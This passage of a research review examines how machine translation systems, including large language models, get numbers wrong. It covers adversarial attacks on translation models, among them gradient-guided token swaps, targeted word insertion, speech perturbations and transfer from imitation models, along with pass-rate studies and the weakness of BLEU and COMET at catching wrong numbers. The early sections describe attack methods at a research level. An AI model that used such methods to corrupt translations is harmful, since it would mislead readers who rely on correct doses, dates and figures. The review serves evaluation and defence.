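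One of their examples contains a wrong number that they didn't set out to cause. A German sentence says that a woman named Auguste entered a medical institution in Frankfurt in 1901. The attack misspelled her name, and the English translation of the edited sentence gave the year as 1931. But the translation of the original sentence also said 1931, so the edit didn't cause the error. Anyone who checked only the edited sentence's translation would have counted the edit as a successful attack on a number.

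Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, tried to make a chosen word appear anywhere in the translation. Their method also needs full access to the model, but it adjusts the embeddings of the entire sentence instead of ranking whole-token swaps. It moves the embeddings in the direction that makes the chosen word more probable, replaces each with the embedding of the nearest real token, and repeats these steps until the word appears. A penalty for straying from the original meaning limits the changes.

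On 1,000 sentences for each language pair, Sadrizadeh and colleagues got the word for "war" into 99% of French translations and 84% of German ones. The German rate is within the range Wallace and colleagues reached on their imitation models (77–87.5%), even though Sadrizadeh's task was easier because the word could go anywhere. Both groups had full access to the models they attacked. Sadrizadeh and colleagues report that success fell sharply when they fixed the position in advance. An attack on a number has to work at a fixed position, since the wrong dose must appear where the right one was.

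A successful insertion also needn't be a translation error. In one of their examples, they wanted to insert the word "programme". They changed "bureaucracy" to the misspelling "workforc" near the end of a sentence about a rescue package, and the French for the package changed from "plan de sauvetage" to "programme de sauvetage". Both are reasonable translations. The edit affected a distant word, as an edit to "nurse" might affect a dose, but it did no harm. A changed number is much less likely to be harmless, because 15 mg and 50 mg can't both be correct translations of the same dose.

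Later attacks also target speech. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes how an attacker can add small disturbances to a recording so that Seamless, a speech translation model, outputs a meaning the attacker chose. Larger disturbances worked better but were easier to hear.

### When an edit counts as an attack

If someone changes "friendly" to "hostile" and the translation changes too, the system has done its job. Michel, Li and colleagues, in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, therefore propose that an edit should count only if it preserves the meaning of the source and destroys the meaning of the translation. They turn this into a score:

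S = s + d

Here s is the similarity between the original and edited source, from 0 to 1, and d is the proportion by which the translation's similarity to a correct reference falls. An attack succeeds if S is above 1, which means it damaged the translation more than it damaged the source.

The score depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Take the earlier invented example in which changing "firm" to "company" turned 120 million shares into 1.2 billion. Suppose that a measure of overlapping characters gives s = 0.85, and that the translation's similarity to the reference falls only from 0.90 to 0.86, because nearly all of it is still right:

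d = (0.90 − 0.86) / 0.90 = 0.04, so S = 0.89

By this measure the attack failed, although the translated number is ten times too large. Michel and colleagues allow other measures when an attack has a specific target. If the translation scores 1 for the right quantity and 0 for a wrong one, d becomes 1 and S rises to 1.85.

*Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier results were badly inflated because they ignored changes to the source meaning. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested the targeted-flip method of Wallace and colleagues on English–Chinese news, counting an attack as successful if a chosen word disappeared from the translation. The attack succeeded in 45.6% of cases, but in 67.7% of these successes the edit had removed the corresponding English word, so the Chinese translation correctly omitted it. Only about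 15% of all attacks were valid successes. Replacing 30% of the tokens at random had a higher apparent success rate, 53.9%, but 64% of those successes were also invalid.

These figures can't be used directly to correct the 2020 rates, because Wu and colleagues used a different language pair and only required a word to disappear, whereas the 2020 attack had to make its antonym appear. Still, the 2020 tests had the same loophole, since their rules kept the antonym out of the edited source but let the search replace the original word.

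Wu and colleagues propose that an attack must leave the targeted word unedited, keep the sentence fluent and meaningful, and remove from the output every translation of that word listed in a bilingual dictionary. Under these conditions, random replacement succeeded only 10.6% of the time against a transformer, and the targeted-flip method 34.5%. Their method reached 72.9% by adjusting the probabilities of many replacements at once, with a penalty for unnatural wording. However, people who rated 100 of its edited sentences judged only 34% meaningful and 60% mediocre. Wu and colleagues targeted nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so their results don't include a rate for numbers either.

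The ban on editing the targeted word would exclude the change from 100°F to 102°F, which seems too strict for numbers. The ban exists because it is hard to determine automatically how a translation should change when the targeted word changes, but the new answer is easy to work out for a temperature. The ban does make sense for edits like "nurse" to "doctor", where the dose must stay the same. A test of numbers could report the two kinds of edit separately.

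Zhang and colleagues point out that antonyms can have similar embeddings, just as synonyms can, so using embeddings to find harmless substitutes may reverse the meaning. A number's neighbours are quite likely to be other numbers because, like "win" and "lost", they appear in the same kinds of sentence.

Sometimes the input changes but the translation doesn't, as when "win" became "lost" in the election sentence and the Chinese stayed the same. Targeted flips don't look for this failure, but another method from Wallace and colleagues could find it. They started with a sentence such as "I will kill you" and replaced as many tokens as possible with nonsense without changing the German. This worked on about 90% of inputs to the imitation models, and 11–17.5% of those attacks transferred to the services. They didn't try restricting the replacements to numbers to search for quantities that can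 change in the input without changing the translation, like the train time in the earlier example.

Attacks that preserve a sentence's meaning also seem less likely to transfer from one translation system to another. *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation using Paraphrase* (Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) tested paraphrased sentences on eight systems. An attack that succeeded on one system seldom worked on another, although attacks built against several systems at once were more promising. Zhang and colleagues report strong transfer to Baidu and Bing for their word-replacement method, but the two papers define success differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that an attacker can't count on an edit found on one model to work on the service a particular reader uses.

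### Small edits and current translators

Translation systems have become more robust to noisy input since these attacks. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compared older models with recent multilingual models and large language models. The recent models handled misspellings, abbreviations and other noise far better, even when the older ones translated clean text equally well. None of the open language models was trained specifically to handle noise. But accidental noise is a weaker test than a search for the worst possible edit, and a model that handles "tempreature" well may still get 102°F wrong.

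*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that realistic typos, based on each language's keyboard layout, lowered the performance of both small and large models. Translation from English tended to be less affected than translation into English. In one example, typos in the English, German and Russian versions of a question stopped a model from giving the correct answer, 500.

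Older designs can fail on edits that would seem trivial to any reader. In an example from Zou, Huang and Chen (2025), *Extend Adversarial Policy Against Neural Machine Translation via Unknown Token*, a Chinese sentence about an unprecedented number of complaints was translated well into English. Replacing the word for "many" with an emphatic form, 许许多多, produced a garbled translation that began with "he said". They also explain why a search over tokens misses some edits. Misspelling "pineapple" as "pienapple" changes its tokens from "pine" and "apple" to "pi", "en" and "apple". The ranking formula compares only one-for-one replacements, so it doesn't cover an edit that adds a token. Inserting a digit into a number can cause the same problem if it changes where the tokeniser splits the number.

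In 2026, researchers were still using automatic searches of this kind, but mainly to create harder tests for translation systems that do too well on existing ones. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) use gradients to shortlist token replacements and then test a sample of them, much as the 2020 attack did. The gradients come from a model that predicts how hard a text is to translate, so the method doesn't need access to the translation system. Across 200 texts, five target languages and three translation models, the edits lowered the average automatic quality score from 0.93 to 0.82.

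Their method isn't designed to preserve meaning. In one example, a sentence about a report presented "at 12.00 GMT today" becomes one about an odd old man who insulted Marta at the market. The new sentence is harder to translate, but it no longer includes the time, so researchers can't use the pair to learn how the system handles numbers.

Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to rewrite English texts, rewarding it when the predicted quality of the translation fell. The average quality score for two open translation models dropped from 0.63 to 0.48, while the rewritten texts had fewer grammatical errors than the originals. At first they gave larger rewards for staying closer to the original meaning, but the model then made only minimal edits and its training broke down earlier. They switched to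 a looser requirement on meaning, which suits their purpose but makes the method less suited to finding one-word changes.

None of these tests of recent systems isolates numbers. A mistranslated idiom, a wrong name or a wrong dose could each lower an overall quality score, and the published averages don't separate them. Kaye writes that the study by Tang and colleagues appears to be the only systematic one on translating numbers. That overlooks the 2021 tests by Wang and colleagues, but few researchers have studied the area. Tang and colleagues built their test from real business data and didn't search for edits that would make a model fail. So nobody has published the rate at which a small edit found by such a search produces a wrong number, either for the systems of 2020 or for today's language models. Wang and colleagues came closest, by systematically changing the number in a sentence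 while keeping the rest fixed.

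## How often do systems fail when numbers are varied systematically?

The attack that turned 100°F into 22°C shows that an edit can produce a wrong number, but not how often wrong numbers occur, because it came from a search for failures only. To measure the frequency, researchers choose a set of numbers in advance, put all of them through a system and report the pass rate, the share of test sentences in which the number comes out exactly right.

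### Random numbers in fixed sentences

The sentences that Wang and colleagues filled with random numbers came from texts about COVID-19 and from Wikipedia. One of these templates says how many confirmed cases there have been to date, with a gap for the figure. The researchers tested four skills, with five templates for each, and used 25 number formats in all:

- whole numbers of one to ten digits
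- decimals with one to four places
- numbers of four to ten digits with separators
- number words built on "hundred", "thousand", "million" or "trillion", including mixed forms such as "100.01 million"

They ran the sentences through two commercial services, A and B, and through published research models that had done well in translation competitions. They tested translation both to and from English for German, Chinese, Tamil and Nepali, but service B didn't support Nepali.

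Whole numbers were the easiest, with an average pass rate of 92.4% across the three sets of systems. Decimals averaged 86.3%, numbers with separators 82.2% and number words 70.8%. Number words scored low partly because they include numbers like "100.01 million", whose large unit has to be converted in some language pairs. But service B also passed only 67.5% of number words from English into German, where "million" needs no conversion.

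The separator results fit the explanation that systems struggle when the comma and point swap roles. Both services passed every number in this group when translating from English into Chinese, which uses the same separators, but passed 83.3% and 80% when translating into German, which swaps them.

Overall, service B averaged 90.4%, service A 80.6% and the research models 77.8%. These averages are misleading for two reasons. The first is a mistake in the published table, which gives service A's average for number words as 61.1%, although the eight results behind it average 73.0%. Correcting it raises service A's overall average to 83.6% and the average for number words across systems to 74.8%, which is still the lowest of the four skills.

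The second reason is that Nepali pulled down the averages of service A and the research models, while service B's average didn't include it. On the three languages that all of them handled, service A averaged 95.5%, service B 90.4% and the research models 88.7%, although service B's published average was higher than service A's.

Wang and colleagues also write that results are similar in both directions and conclude that translating numbers is "a symmetric problem". For Nepali, the separate pass rates show the opposite:

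| Skill | Service A, into Nepali | Service A, into English | Research model, into Nepali | Research model, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 18% | 98% | 70% | 88% |
| Decimals | 17.2% | 96.9% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Number words | 7.5% | 46.7% | 65% | 5.3% |
| Separators | 16.7% | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Average | 14.9% | 80.4% | 66.8% | 23.7% |

Service A usually failed when translating into Nepali, while the research model usually failed when translating from it. Averaging the two systems gives 40.8% into Nepali and 52.1% into English, a modest difference because the opposite patterns largely cancel out. The paper attributes the research model's poor overall score to translation into Nepali, but its table shows that the model did worse into English. The model still got 88% of whole numbers right in that direction, so it could read Nepali digits. It seems to have struggled when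 a number also contained a decimal mark, a separator or a word.

Results also differed by direction in other languages. Service B passed every whole number from English into Chinese but only 78% from Chinese into English. The research model passed 95% of number words from English into German but 65.7% from German into English. Someone who tests a service in one direction can't assume the result holds for the other.

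The samples were small. The paper lists 50 sentences for whole numbers, 40 each for decimals and number words, and 35 for separators, so service A's 18% means 9 correct sentences out of 50. The listed counts can't be right everywhere, because one success in 40 is 2.5%, so a pass rate of 1.6% for decimals must come from a larger set. Even a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, since a system that gets 5% of numbers wrong would still pass 50 out of 50 about one time in 13 (0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077). These 50 sentences also shared five templates, so they weren't independent trials.

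We also learn less about small edits from this design than its description as a set of small variations suggests. If the 50 whole-number sentences were spread evenly over five templates and ten lengths, each combination had only one number, so no two sentences would differ in just one digit. Filling the templates with random numbers also tends to change nearly every digit, because two random seven-digit numbers match in fewer than one position on average. The pass rates measure how often systems fail across a range of numbers, but not how often changing 61 to 62 breaks a translation that was right before.

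Templates are still the best way to find out which kinds of numbers cause failures, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. Wang and colleagues found, for instance, that failures became more likely with larger whole numbers and longer decimals.

### Numbers without a sentence

Reddy and colleagues went further and removed the sentence altogether. They wrote 30 numbers in each of 20 scripts and asked language models to convert them into ordinary digits, accepting only exact matches. Four large models did well on most scripts, but each had gaps, and the gaps were in different places:

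| Script | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari (Hindi, Nepali) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Perso-Arabic | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chinese | 100% | 80% | 37% | 20% |
| Myanmar | 100% | 100% | 43% | 0% |
| Osmanya (Somali) | 7% | 47% | 97% | 13% |

Rarity again explains only some of this. Osmanya digits didn't appear in the training text that Reddy and colleagues sampled. But Perso-Arabic digits were the most common after ordinary ones, at 12.2% of the total, and Claude still got a third of them wrong. A user who switched models to fix errors in Chinese numbers might get new errors in Persian ones.

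Reddy and colleagues suggest that most conversion errors come from failing to recognise the script, because models that couldn't name a script usually couldn't convert its digits either. But Llama named the Myanmar script correctly every time and converted none of the numbers, and the same happened with Adlam, a West African script.

For the arithmetic part of the study, the researchers wrote 500 sums, then discarded 109 because the numbers were so large that every model in a first trial failed. That makes sense if the aim is to compare scripts, since a sum that every model fails can't be used to compare them, but it means the accuracy figures leave out some of the hardest numbers.

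Passing a conversion test is also no guarantee that a model will get the number right in the middle of a sentence.

### Numbers from real documents

Tang and colleagues, who work at Huawei's translation centre, argue that templates may be a poor guide to how systems perform in practice. They collected numbers from real business data in Chinese and English and sorted them into ten types. For each number they wrote the acceptable translations by hand, and an output passed if it matched any of them. "2.82 billion" had seven acceptable translations, ranging from plain digits to Chinese words.

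They tested nine models that anyone can download, with about 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the settings a model learns in training). The table gives their average pass rate for each kind of number, with the number of test items in brackets.

| Kind of number | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Large units ("2.82 billion") | 81.9% (693) | 78.0% (197) |
| Ranges ("between 300 and 500") | 90.9% (165) | 89.4% (413) |
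| Decimals | 98.8% (252) | 99.2% (252) |
| Number strings (phone, patent and staff numbers) | 97.0% (190) | 98.6% (1,174) |
| Fractions | 92.0% (45) | 81.1% (23) |
| Ratios | 88.5% (36) | 96.9% (51) |
| Negative numbers | 94.4% (83) | 93.7% (41) |
| Formulas | 84.7% (19) | 84.6% (32) |
| Ordinals ("62nd") | 95.1% (336) | 96.1% (700) |
| Special formats ("three-fold") | 93.1% (131) | 87.1% (97) |

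Systems made errors even on number strings, which they only have to copy. Tang and colleagues explain that a model can treat an identification number as a quantity and add commas to it. Models can also interpret a number instead of translating it. One translated "ranked 4th place" as the Chinese for winning a bronze medal, which means third place.

The low average for large units into Chinese is based on 693 items, and several models did badly, including Mistral-7B, which passed only 44.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B, which passed 74.3%. The low average into English depends heavily on one model, BLOOMZ-7B-MT, which passed 11.1%. The other eight averaged 86.4% on large units and 83.1% on fractions, so without BLOOMZ, fractions would have the lowest average. But there are only 23 fractions in that direction, so a single item changes a model's score by more than four points.

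Bigger models weren't consistently better. Between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the pass rate on large units rose from 74.3% to 90.4% into Chinese but fell from 87.3% to 82.7% into English. Their averages over all ten kinds were almost the same, at 93.4% and 93.5% into Chinese and 93.5% and 92.6% into English. GLM-4-9B-Chat, which has about 9 billion parameters, had the best average in both directions, with 97.2% into Chinese and 96.2% into English.

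Tang and colleagues also report that the larger Llama was clearly worse at translating ratios and formulas into Chinese, but the difference comes from only a few items. Scores fell from 97.2% to 83.3% on 36 ratios, a difference of five items, and from 94.7% to 84.2% on 19 formulas, a difference of two. The mixed results on large units, with hundreds of items, are better evidence that model size alone doesn't determine how well a system translates numbers.

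The business data has the advantage that nobody invented its numbers to trip up a system, but it represents only one company's documents. Over a third of the English items are large units, and nearly two fifths of the Chinese items are number strings. A hospital or a newspaper would have a different mix.

### Marks for value and marks for format

Kaye tested number localisation between English and German on sentences from European Parliament debates, European Medicines Agency documents and news commentary, using the human translations in those collections as the answers. Five models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters each received 700 inputs: 100 with clock times, 300 with dates and 300 with numbers. Each translated item could earn one point for the correct value and one for the correct format.

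When simply asked to translate, the general-purpose language models Qwen3-4B and Qwen2-7B averaged 78.9% and 70.9%. The three models built for translation did much worse. TowerInstruct-7B averaged 48.7%, the 2-billion-parameter SalamandraTA model averaged 29.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 24.0%. The larger SalamandraTA model was again no better than the smaller one.

These averages combine errors in value and format, so they don't show how often a number was wrong. A score of 50% could mean that half the items were perfect and half completely wrong, or that every value was right and every format wrong. The marking software also gave no points for values written out in words, even correct ones such as "fourteenth of February twenty twenty three" for 14.02.2023. Kaye says the SalamandraTA models often wrote values out this way, which explains part of their low scores.

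Some of the failures did change the quantity. Models translated "14 Uhr" (2 pm) as 2:30 pm, or gave the month and year of a date without the day. Kaye also reports that a model changed "17/02/2014" to "seventeenth February two thousand twenty four". Kaye describes the value as correct, although the year is off by ten. Either the model got the year wrong or the paper misprints its output.

The scoring could also miss errors in dates because the software accepted both American and British orders of day and month. A translation that swapped the two could pass, even though it could cause a reader to turn up on the wrong day.

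Scores from Tang's study and Kaye's can't be compared directly because the tests differed. Two models appear in both studies. TowerInstruct-7B averaged 92.8% into Chinese and 95.4% into English in Tang's test but 48.7% in Kaye's, and Qwen2-7B scored 95.1% and 91.8% in Tang's but 70.9% in Kaye's. Tang gave credit for any acceptable form of the right value, whereas Kaye also required a particular format. The studies also used different languages and selected numbers differently. Kaye's software picked only numbers with a separator or decimal mark, which excluded numbers like the one in "15 mg".

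A small change to the instructions also affected the scores. Kaye repeated the test after adding a code for the regional variety to the name of the target language, so that "English" became "English (en_GB)". The average for plain translation hardly changed, from 50.3% to 49.8%. But Qwen3-4B's score for clock times from German into English fell from 74.7% to 37.7%, while its score for dates rose from 64.1% to 74.9%. The combined scoring doesn't show whether the model got more times wrong or wrote the right times in a format the software rejected. Either way, changes this large are a good reason not to read much into a result from a single wording.

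### Errors in finished translations

Researchers can also examine translations made for another purpose. Many tests of language models exist only in English, so developers translate them by machine to see how well models work in other languages. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, audited five such tests that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. Professional linguists marked the errors in 225 translated questions, 25 for each of nine languages.

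The audit turned up several wrong quantities:

- A Danish version of a law question gave a piece of land as 200 acres at first and as 200 hectares later on. Two hundred hectares is about 494 acres, so the land grew to almost two and a half times its size.
- A Romanian maths question priced almonds at $10 a kilogram instead of $10 a pound. Ten dollars a pound is about $22 a kilogram, so the translation more than halved the price.
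- A French history question moved the period from 600 to 1450 C.E. to the years before the common era.
- A Slovenian maths question changed feet and cubic feet to metres and cubic metres, which made the calculation invalid.

In another case, the distance from a boy's home to his school was 2 miles in the English text and 3 km in the Danish translation. Two miles is 3.2 km, so most readers of a story would accept the conversion, but in a maths question it changes the answer. Whether a rounded conversion counts as an error depends on what the reader needs the number for, so testers have to decide how to score such cases before they calculate a pass rate.

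In the cases of the land and the almonds, the digits were right but the unit was wrong. Wang and colleagues filled templates with random numbers, left the units unchanged, and checked whether the number was right. A test like that would rarely find an acre that turned into a hectare halfway through a text, and no test made of single sentences could find the inconsistency between the two mentions. An audit's main strength is that it can reveal errors nobody thought to test for.

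The linguists may not have counted number errors, because they sorted errors into types such as omission, mistranslation and untranslated text, with no separate type for numbers. The examples above are hand-picked, so they show that DeepL made these errors but not how often. The translations date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't describe DeepL's current models.

Thellmann and colleagues used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to mark errors in a larger set, and it marked at least one in the translations behind 63% of the recorded answers. That figure covers errors of every kind, including awkward phrasing, so it should not be read as a rate of number errors. The places GPT-5.2 marked also often differed from those the linguists marked.

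### Current models and services

Most of these results are for older systems. Searches in October 2026 found no published pass rate for numbers in sentences translated by a leading language model of 2026 or by a current commercial service. Tang and colleagues include Google Translate in a single example, without a score. The annual Conference on Machine Translation compares strong commercial models, but *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) scores Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and anonymous online services on overall quality, with no separate score for numbers.

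The nearest recent figure is from *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a project that translated test questions into many languages. It reports that in every language, at least 98.6% of the numbers in two sets of English maths problems reappeared in the translations. The check first converted digits from other scripts, so Bengali or Arabic numerals didn't count as errors.

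This suggests that current methods rarely lose a number from a maths problem. It doesn't mean that they get only 1.4% of numbers wrong, because the check looked for missing numbers and would overlook a changed unit or two numbers that swapped places. A number correctly written as a word may have counted as missing, which would make the figure too high. The check also covered only translations that had already passed a structural check. A problem left in English would score 100%, because all its numbers would still be there. The same audit found that the relevant text had stayed in English in 274 translations, 1.2% of those it checked.

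Maths problems are also unusually easy to translate in one respect, because the translator can copy most of the digits. The translator has no reason to turn an equation's 12 into "twelve" or convert it to another unit.

*Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026) uses the same measure as a filter. The researchers had Gemini and GPT models translate maths problems with instructions to preserve every number exactly. They discarded any translation in which fewer than 80% of the original numbers reappeared, and had the model try again. They write that this blocked numerical errors in advance, but a problem with ten numbers could lose two and still pass. The filter improves the remaining translations but doesn't measure how often the models made mistakes before filtering.

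### Why there is no everyday error rate

None of these studies can tell someone how likely a translation service is to get the next number wrong. To work that out, one would have to weight each kind of number by how often people translate it:

everyday error rate = sum of (share of each kind × error rate for that kind)

In Tang's results, Mistral-7B's pass rate depends heavily on how the ten kinds are weighted. If all ten count equally, it passes 84.8% into Chinese and 85.0% into English, which makes it look equally reliable in both directions. Weighting each kind by its number of items in the data gives 74.6% into Chinese, where about one number in four is wrong, and 92.3% into English, where about one in 13 is wrong.

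The difference comes mostly from the mix. Large units make up 35.5% of the English items, and Mistral gets 55.5% of them wrong:

0.355 × 0.555 = 0.197

Large units account for almost 20 of the 25.4 percentage points of error. Of the Chinese items, 39.4% are number strings, and Mistral copies 98.5% of those correctly. The model would therefore be fairly reliable for a company that mostly translates parts lists, but too unreliable for one that mostly translates financial reports.

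The results also depend on which numbers and sentences each test includes. Wang and colleagues gave ten-digit numbers as much weight as one-digit numbers, although people surely write "3" far more often than a random figure in the billions. Since longer numbers failed more often, their pass rates for whole numbers may be too low for ordinary texts. Kaye's selection leaves out plain whole numbers, which biases the results in the same direction. On the other hand, all three studies mostly use single, cleanly written sentences, so they would miss errors caused by typing mistakes, badly scanned tables or long documents in which a unit appears only once, at the top of a column.

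Translation providers are best placed to measure how often systems get numbers wrong in everyday use, because they receive the texts that people translate. Outside researchers would need a random sample of those texts, many of which are private. They would also need people to check the numbers, and would have to repeat the work for each language pair, in each direction, whenever a provider changed its model.

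The sample would have to be large if errors are rare. Suppose a provider wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its service gets fewer than one number in 1,000 wrong. It would need about 3,000 numbers, chosen independently, without a single error:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Wang and colleagues had about 165 sentences for each direction.

Even an accurate error rate per number would understate the risk for a whole document. If a system gets 1% of numbers wrong and the errors are independent, a report with 20 numbers has an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18). The errors probably aren't independent, though. A system that leaves an English decimal point unchanged in one German price is likely to do the same in the rest of the price list, so some documents would contain many wrong numbers and most would contain none.

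## Why do standard quality scores miss a wrong number?

Developers usually compare translation systems by running each one on a set of test sentences and reporting the average score from a metric, a program that rates translation quality. A metric may deduct very little for a wrong number, and averaging over the whole test set makes the deduction even smaller. Developers rarely publish a separate figure for how often each system translates numbers correctly.

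### Counting shared words

BLEU compares a machine translation with a human reference translation. It calculates the proportion of tokens in the translation that also appear in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four tokens. The score is the geometric mean of these four proportions, times 100, with a deduction if the translation is shorter than the reference.

Take a 20-token translation that matches the reference except for one wrong token in the middle. That token spoils one of the 20 single tokens, two of the 19 pairs, three of the 18 sequences of three and four of the 17 sequences of four:

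BLEU = 100 × (19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) = 85.8

Nothing in this calculation depends on what the token means. The same formula gives these scores for other versions of the sentence:

| Translation, compared with a 20-token reference | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Identical | 100 |
| Wrong dose in the middle | 86 |
| Harmless synonym in the middle | 86 |
| Dose missing from the middle | 86 |
| Wrong dose as the last token | 95 |
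| Right dose, but two harmless synonyms well apart | 71 |

A patient would be much safer with the last translation than with the one that scores 95. The size of the error doesn't affect the score either. If the reference has 15 mg and each number is one token, 16 mg and 1500 mg lower the score by the same amount.

To score a whole test set, BLEU adds up the counts from all the sentences before calculating the proportions. If only one token is wrong in 1,000 such sentences, the score falls from 100 to 99.986. Researchers usually report one decimal place, so the score still rounds to 100.0. About 72 of the 1,000 sentences would need a wrong number to lower the score by one point.

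Real translations also differ from the reference in many harmless ways, including the format of times and dates, so even good systems score far below 100.

A related metric, chrF, compares sequences of characters instead of tokens, and chrF++ adds whole words. Changing one digit in a long number leaves many character sequences intact, so the score may drop only slightly.

### Learning from human ratings

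COMET is a learned metric, built by training a multilingual language model on translations that people had rated. It turns the source, the translation and the reference each into a single list of numbers, then combines the lists to calculate a score. A good translation can therefore score well even if its wording differs from the reference.

Learned metrics such as COMET agree with human judgement better overall than BLEU and chrF do. *BLEU Meets COMET* (Glushkova, Zerva and Martins, 2023) compared metrics with expert ratings for three language pairs and four kinds of text. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, COMET averaged 0.321, chrF 0.176 and BLEU 0.150.

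When Amrhein and Sennrich used automatic scores to choose among 100 random translations, they were looking for weaknesses in COMET. They took about 1,000 sentences in each direction between English and German. For each sentence, they compared every candidate with the whole set and chose the one with the highest average score:

average score of h = (1/100) × [u(h, sample 1) + … + u(h, sample 100)]

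Here h is the candidate and u is the metric, which treats each sample as a reference. This method is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. All the metrics scored the same 100 candidates for each sentence, so differences in the results come from the metrics.

Amrhein and Sennrich checked the mismatched numbers by hand and found genuine errors in 4.4% of numbers when they chose translations with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++. The rate was 7.2% with a 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version, even though the 2021 version was trained to predict scores from experts who mark individual errors. In several cases, the chosen translation had a wrong number although most of the 100 samples had the right one.

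Developers normally compare a translation with a human reference, not with random samples, so this test may be unfair to COMET. Amrhein and Sennrich also used each metric to choose the samples closest to two human translations, and COMET's 2021 version did much better. From German into English, the numbers in its choices matched the source slightly better than those in BLEU's, scoring 91.4 out of 100 against 90.8, though chrF++ reached 91.9. From English into German, it was still well behind, with 86.0 against 92.1 for BLEU and 93.6 for chrF++. The 16.6% is therefore partly a result of using COMET in a way its developers hadn't trained it for.

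### How much a wrong digit costs

In a second experiment, Amrhein and Sennrich measured the deduction directly. They took correct human translations and either added, removed or changed one digit in a number, or replaced the whole number. They changed nouns in the same ways, using letters instead of digits. The table shows how far the 2020 version's average score fell.

| Change | Number, German to English | Noun, German to English | Number, English to German | Noun, English to German |
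|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one digit or letter | 0.047 | 0.255 | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Remove one | 0.048 | 0.214 | 0.037 | 0.113 |
| Change one | 0.024 | 0.270 | 0.011 | 0.180 |
| Replace the whole number or noun | 0.064 | 0.320 | 0.040 | 0.347 |

On average, changing a number lowered the score by 0.037, while changing a noun lowered it by 0.232, about six times as much. Part of this gap is reasonable, because changing a letter usually creates a misspelling, while changing a digit creates another valid number. The last row is the fairest comparison, since both changes produce a real but wrong word or number. In that row, a wrong noun still lowered the score five times as much as a wrong number in one direction and almost nine times as much in the other.

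For comparison, replacing the translation with an unrelated sentence lowered the score by 1.277 for translations into English and 1.560 for translations into German. Two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, and either one could score higher. A typical wrong number therefore changed the score by only a third as much as switching between two good translations.

The experimenters repeated the test with human references instead of random samples, and altered the model's own best translations. The deductions rose to 0.068 for numbers and 0.360 for nouns, so the deduction for nouns was still more than five times as large.

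In the test with human references, changing numbers lowered BLEU by 4.54 points, compared with 3.59 for nouns. This can happen without BLEU giving numbers special weight, because a correct number usually matches the reference. A noun often differs from the reference already, and changing it then doesn't lower the score further. With chrF++, changing numbers lowered the score slightly less than changing nouns, by 2.38 points compared with 2.83.

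### Why learned metrics deduct so little

The simplest explanation is that COMET's training data contained too few wrong numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich tested this by adding about 61,000 artificial examples to roughly 640,000 real ones. In each artificial example, they altered a number or a name and lowered the human rating by a fixed 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

The largest penalty raised the average deduction for a changed number to 0.393, slightly above the 0.337 for nouns. The metric's agreement with human ratings of whole systems barely changed. But changing a single digit still lowered the score less than changing a single letter in a noun, and the retrained metric was only somewhat better at choosing translations with the right numbers. It overtook chrF++ but not BLEU from German into English, and did worse than both from English into German. Adding more artificial examples made the results worse.

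The shortage of examples therefore seems to explain much of the problem, but not all of it. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the underlying language model represents different numbers too similarly for further training to separate them. They also suggest that human raters may not have marked translations down for wrong numbers, which would have trained the metric to give such errors little weight.

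The metric's design may also contribute. *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) compared COMET with UniTE, a metric that processes the translation together with the source, the reference or both. UniTE can match individual words across the texts as it processes them, whereas COMET processes each text separately, so "15 mg" and "50 mg" may look almost the same by the time it compares them.

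To test this, Rei and colleagues took English translations of Chinese sentences and inserted critical errors, which change the meaning in a way that could cause harm. They then calculated which words had most influenced each metric's score. For wrong numbers, wrong names and lost negations, this method identified the error less reliably with COMET than with UniTE. The result fits their explanation but is indirect evidence, because the test measured how well a score can be traced to particular words, not how much the score fell.

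### Test sets that contain wrong numbers

In an earlier test, at the 2021 Conference on Machine Translation, organisers took correct translations and swapped a number in each. Most learned metrics usually gave the correct version the higher score, but the two versions were otherwise identical, so even a tiny deduction for the wrong number was enough to pass.

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) contains harder tests, in which the correct and incorrect translations can also differ in wording. It has 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs, each with a good translation and an incorrect one. Its number tests have three levels of difficulty, illustrated here with an invented reference translation: "The ship carried 61 passengers across the lake."

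| Level | Good translation | Incorrect translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ship took 61 passengers across the lake. | The ship took 16 passengers across the lake. |
| 2 | The ship took 61 passengers across the lake. | The ship carried 16 passengers across the lake. |
| 3 | On board the vessel that crossed the lake were 61 people. | The ship carried 16 passengers across the lake. |

At level 3, the incorrect translation differs from the reference only in the number, so a metric that counts shared words will score it higher.

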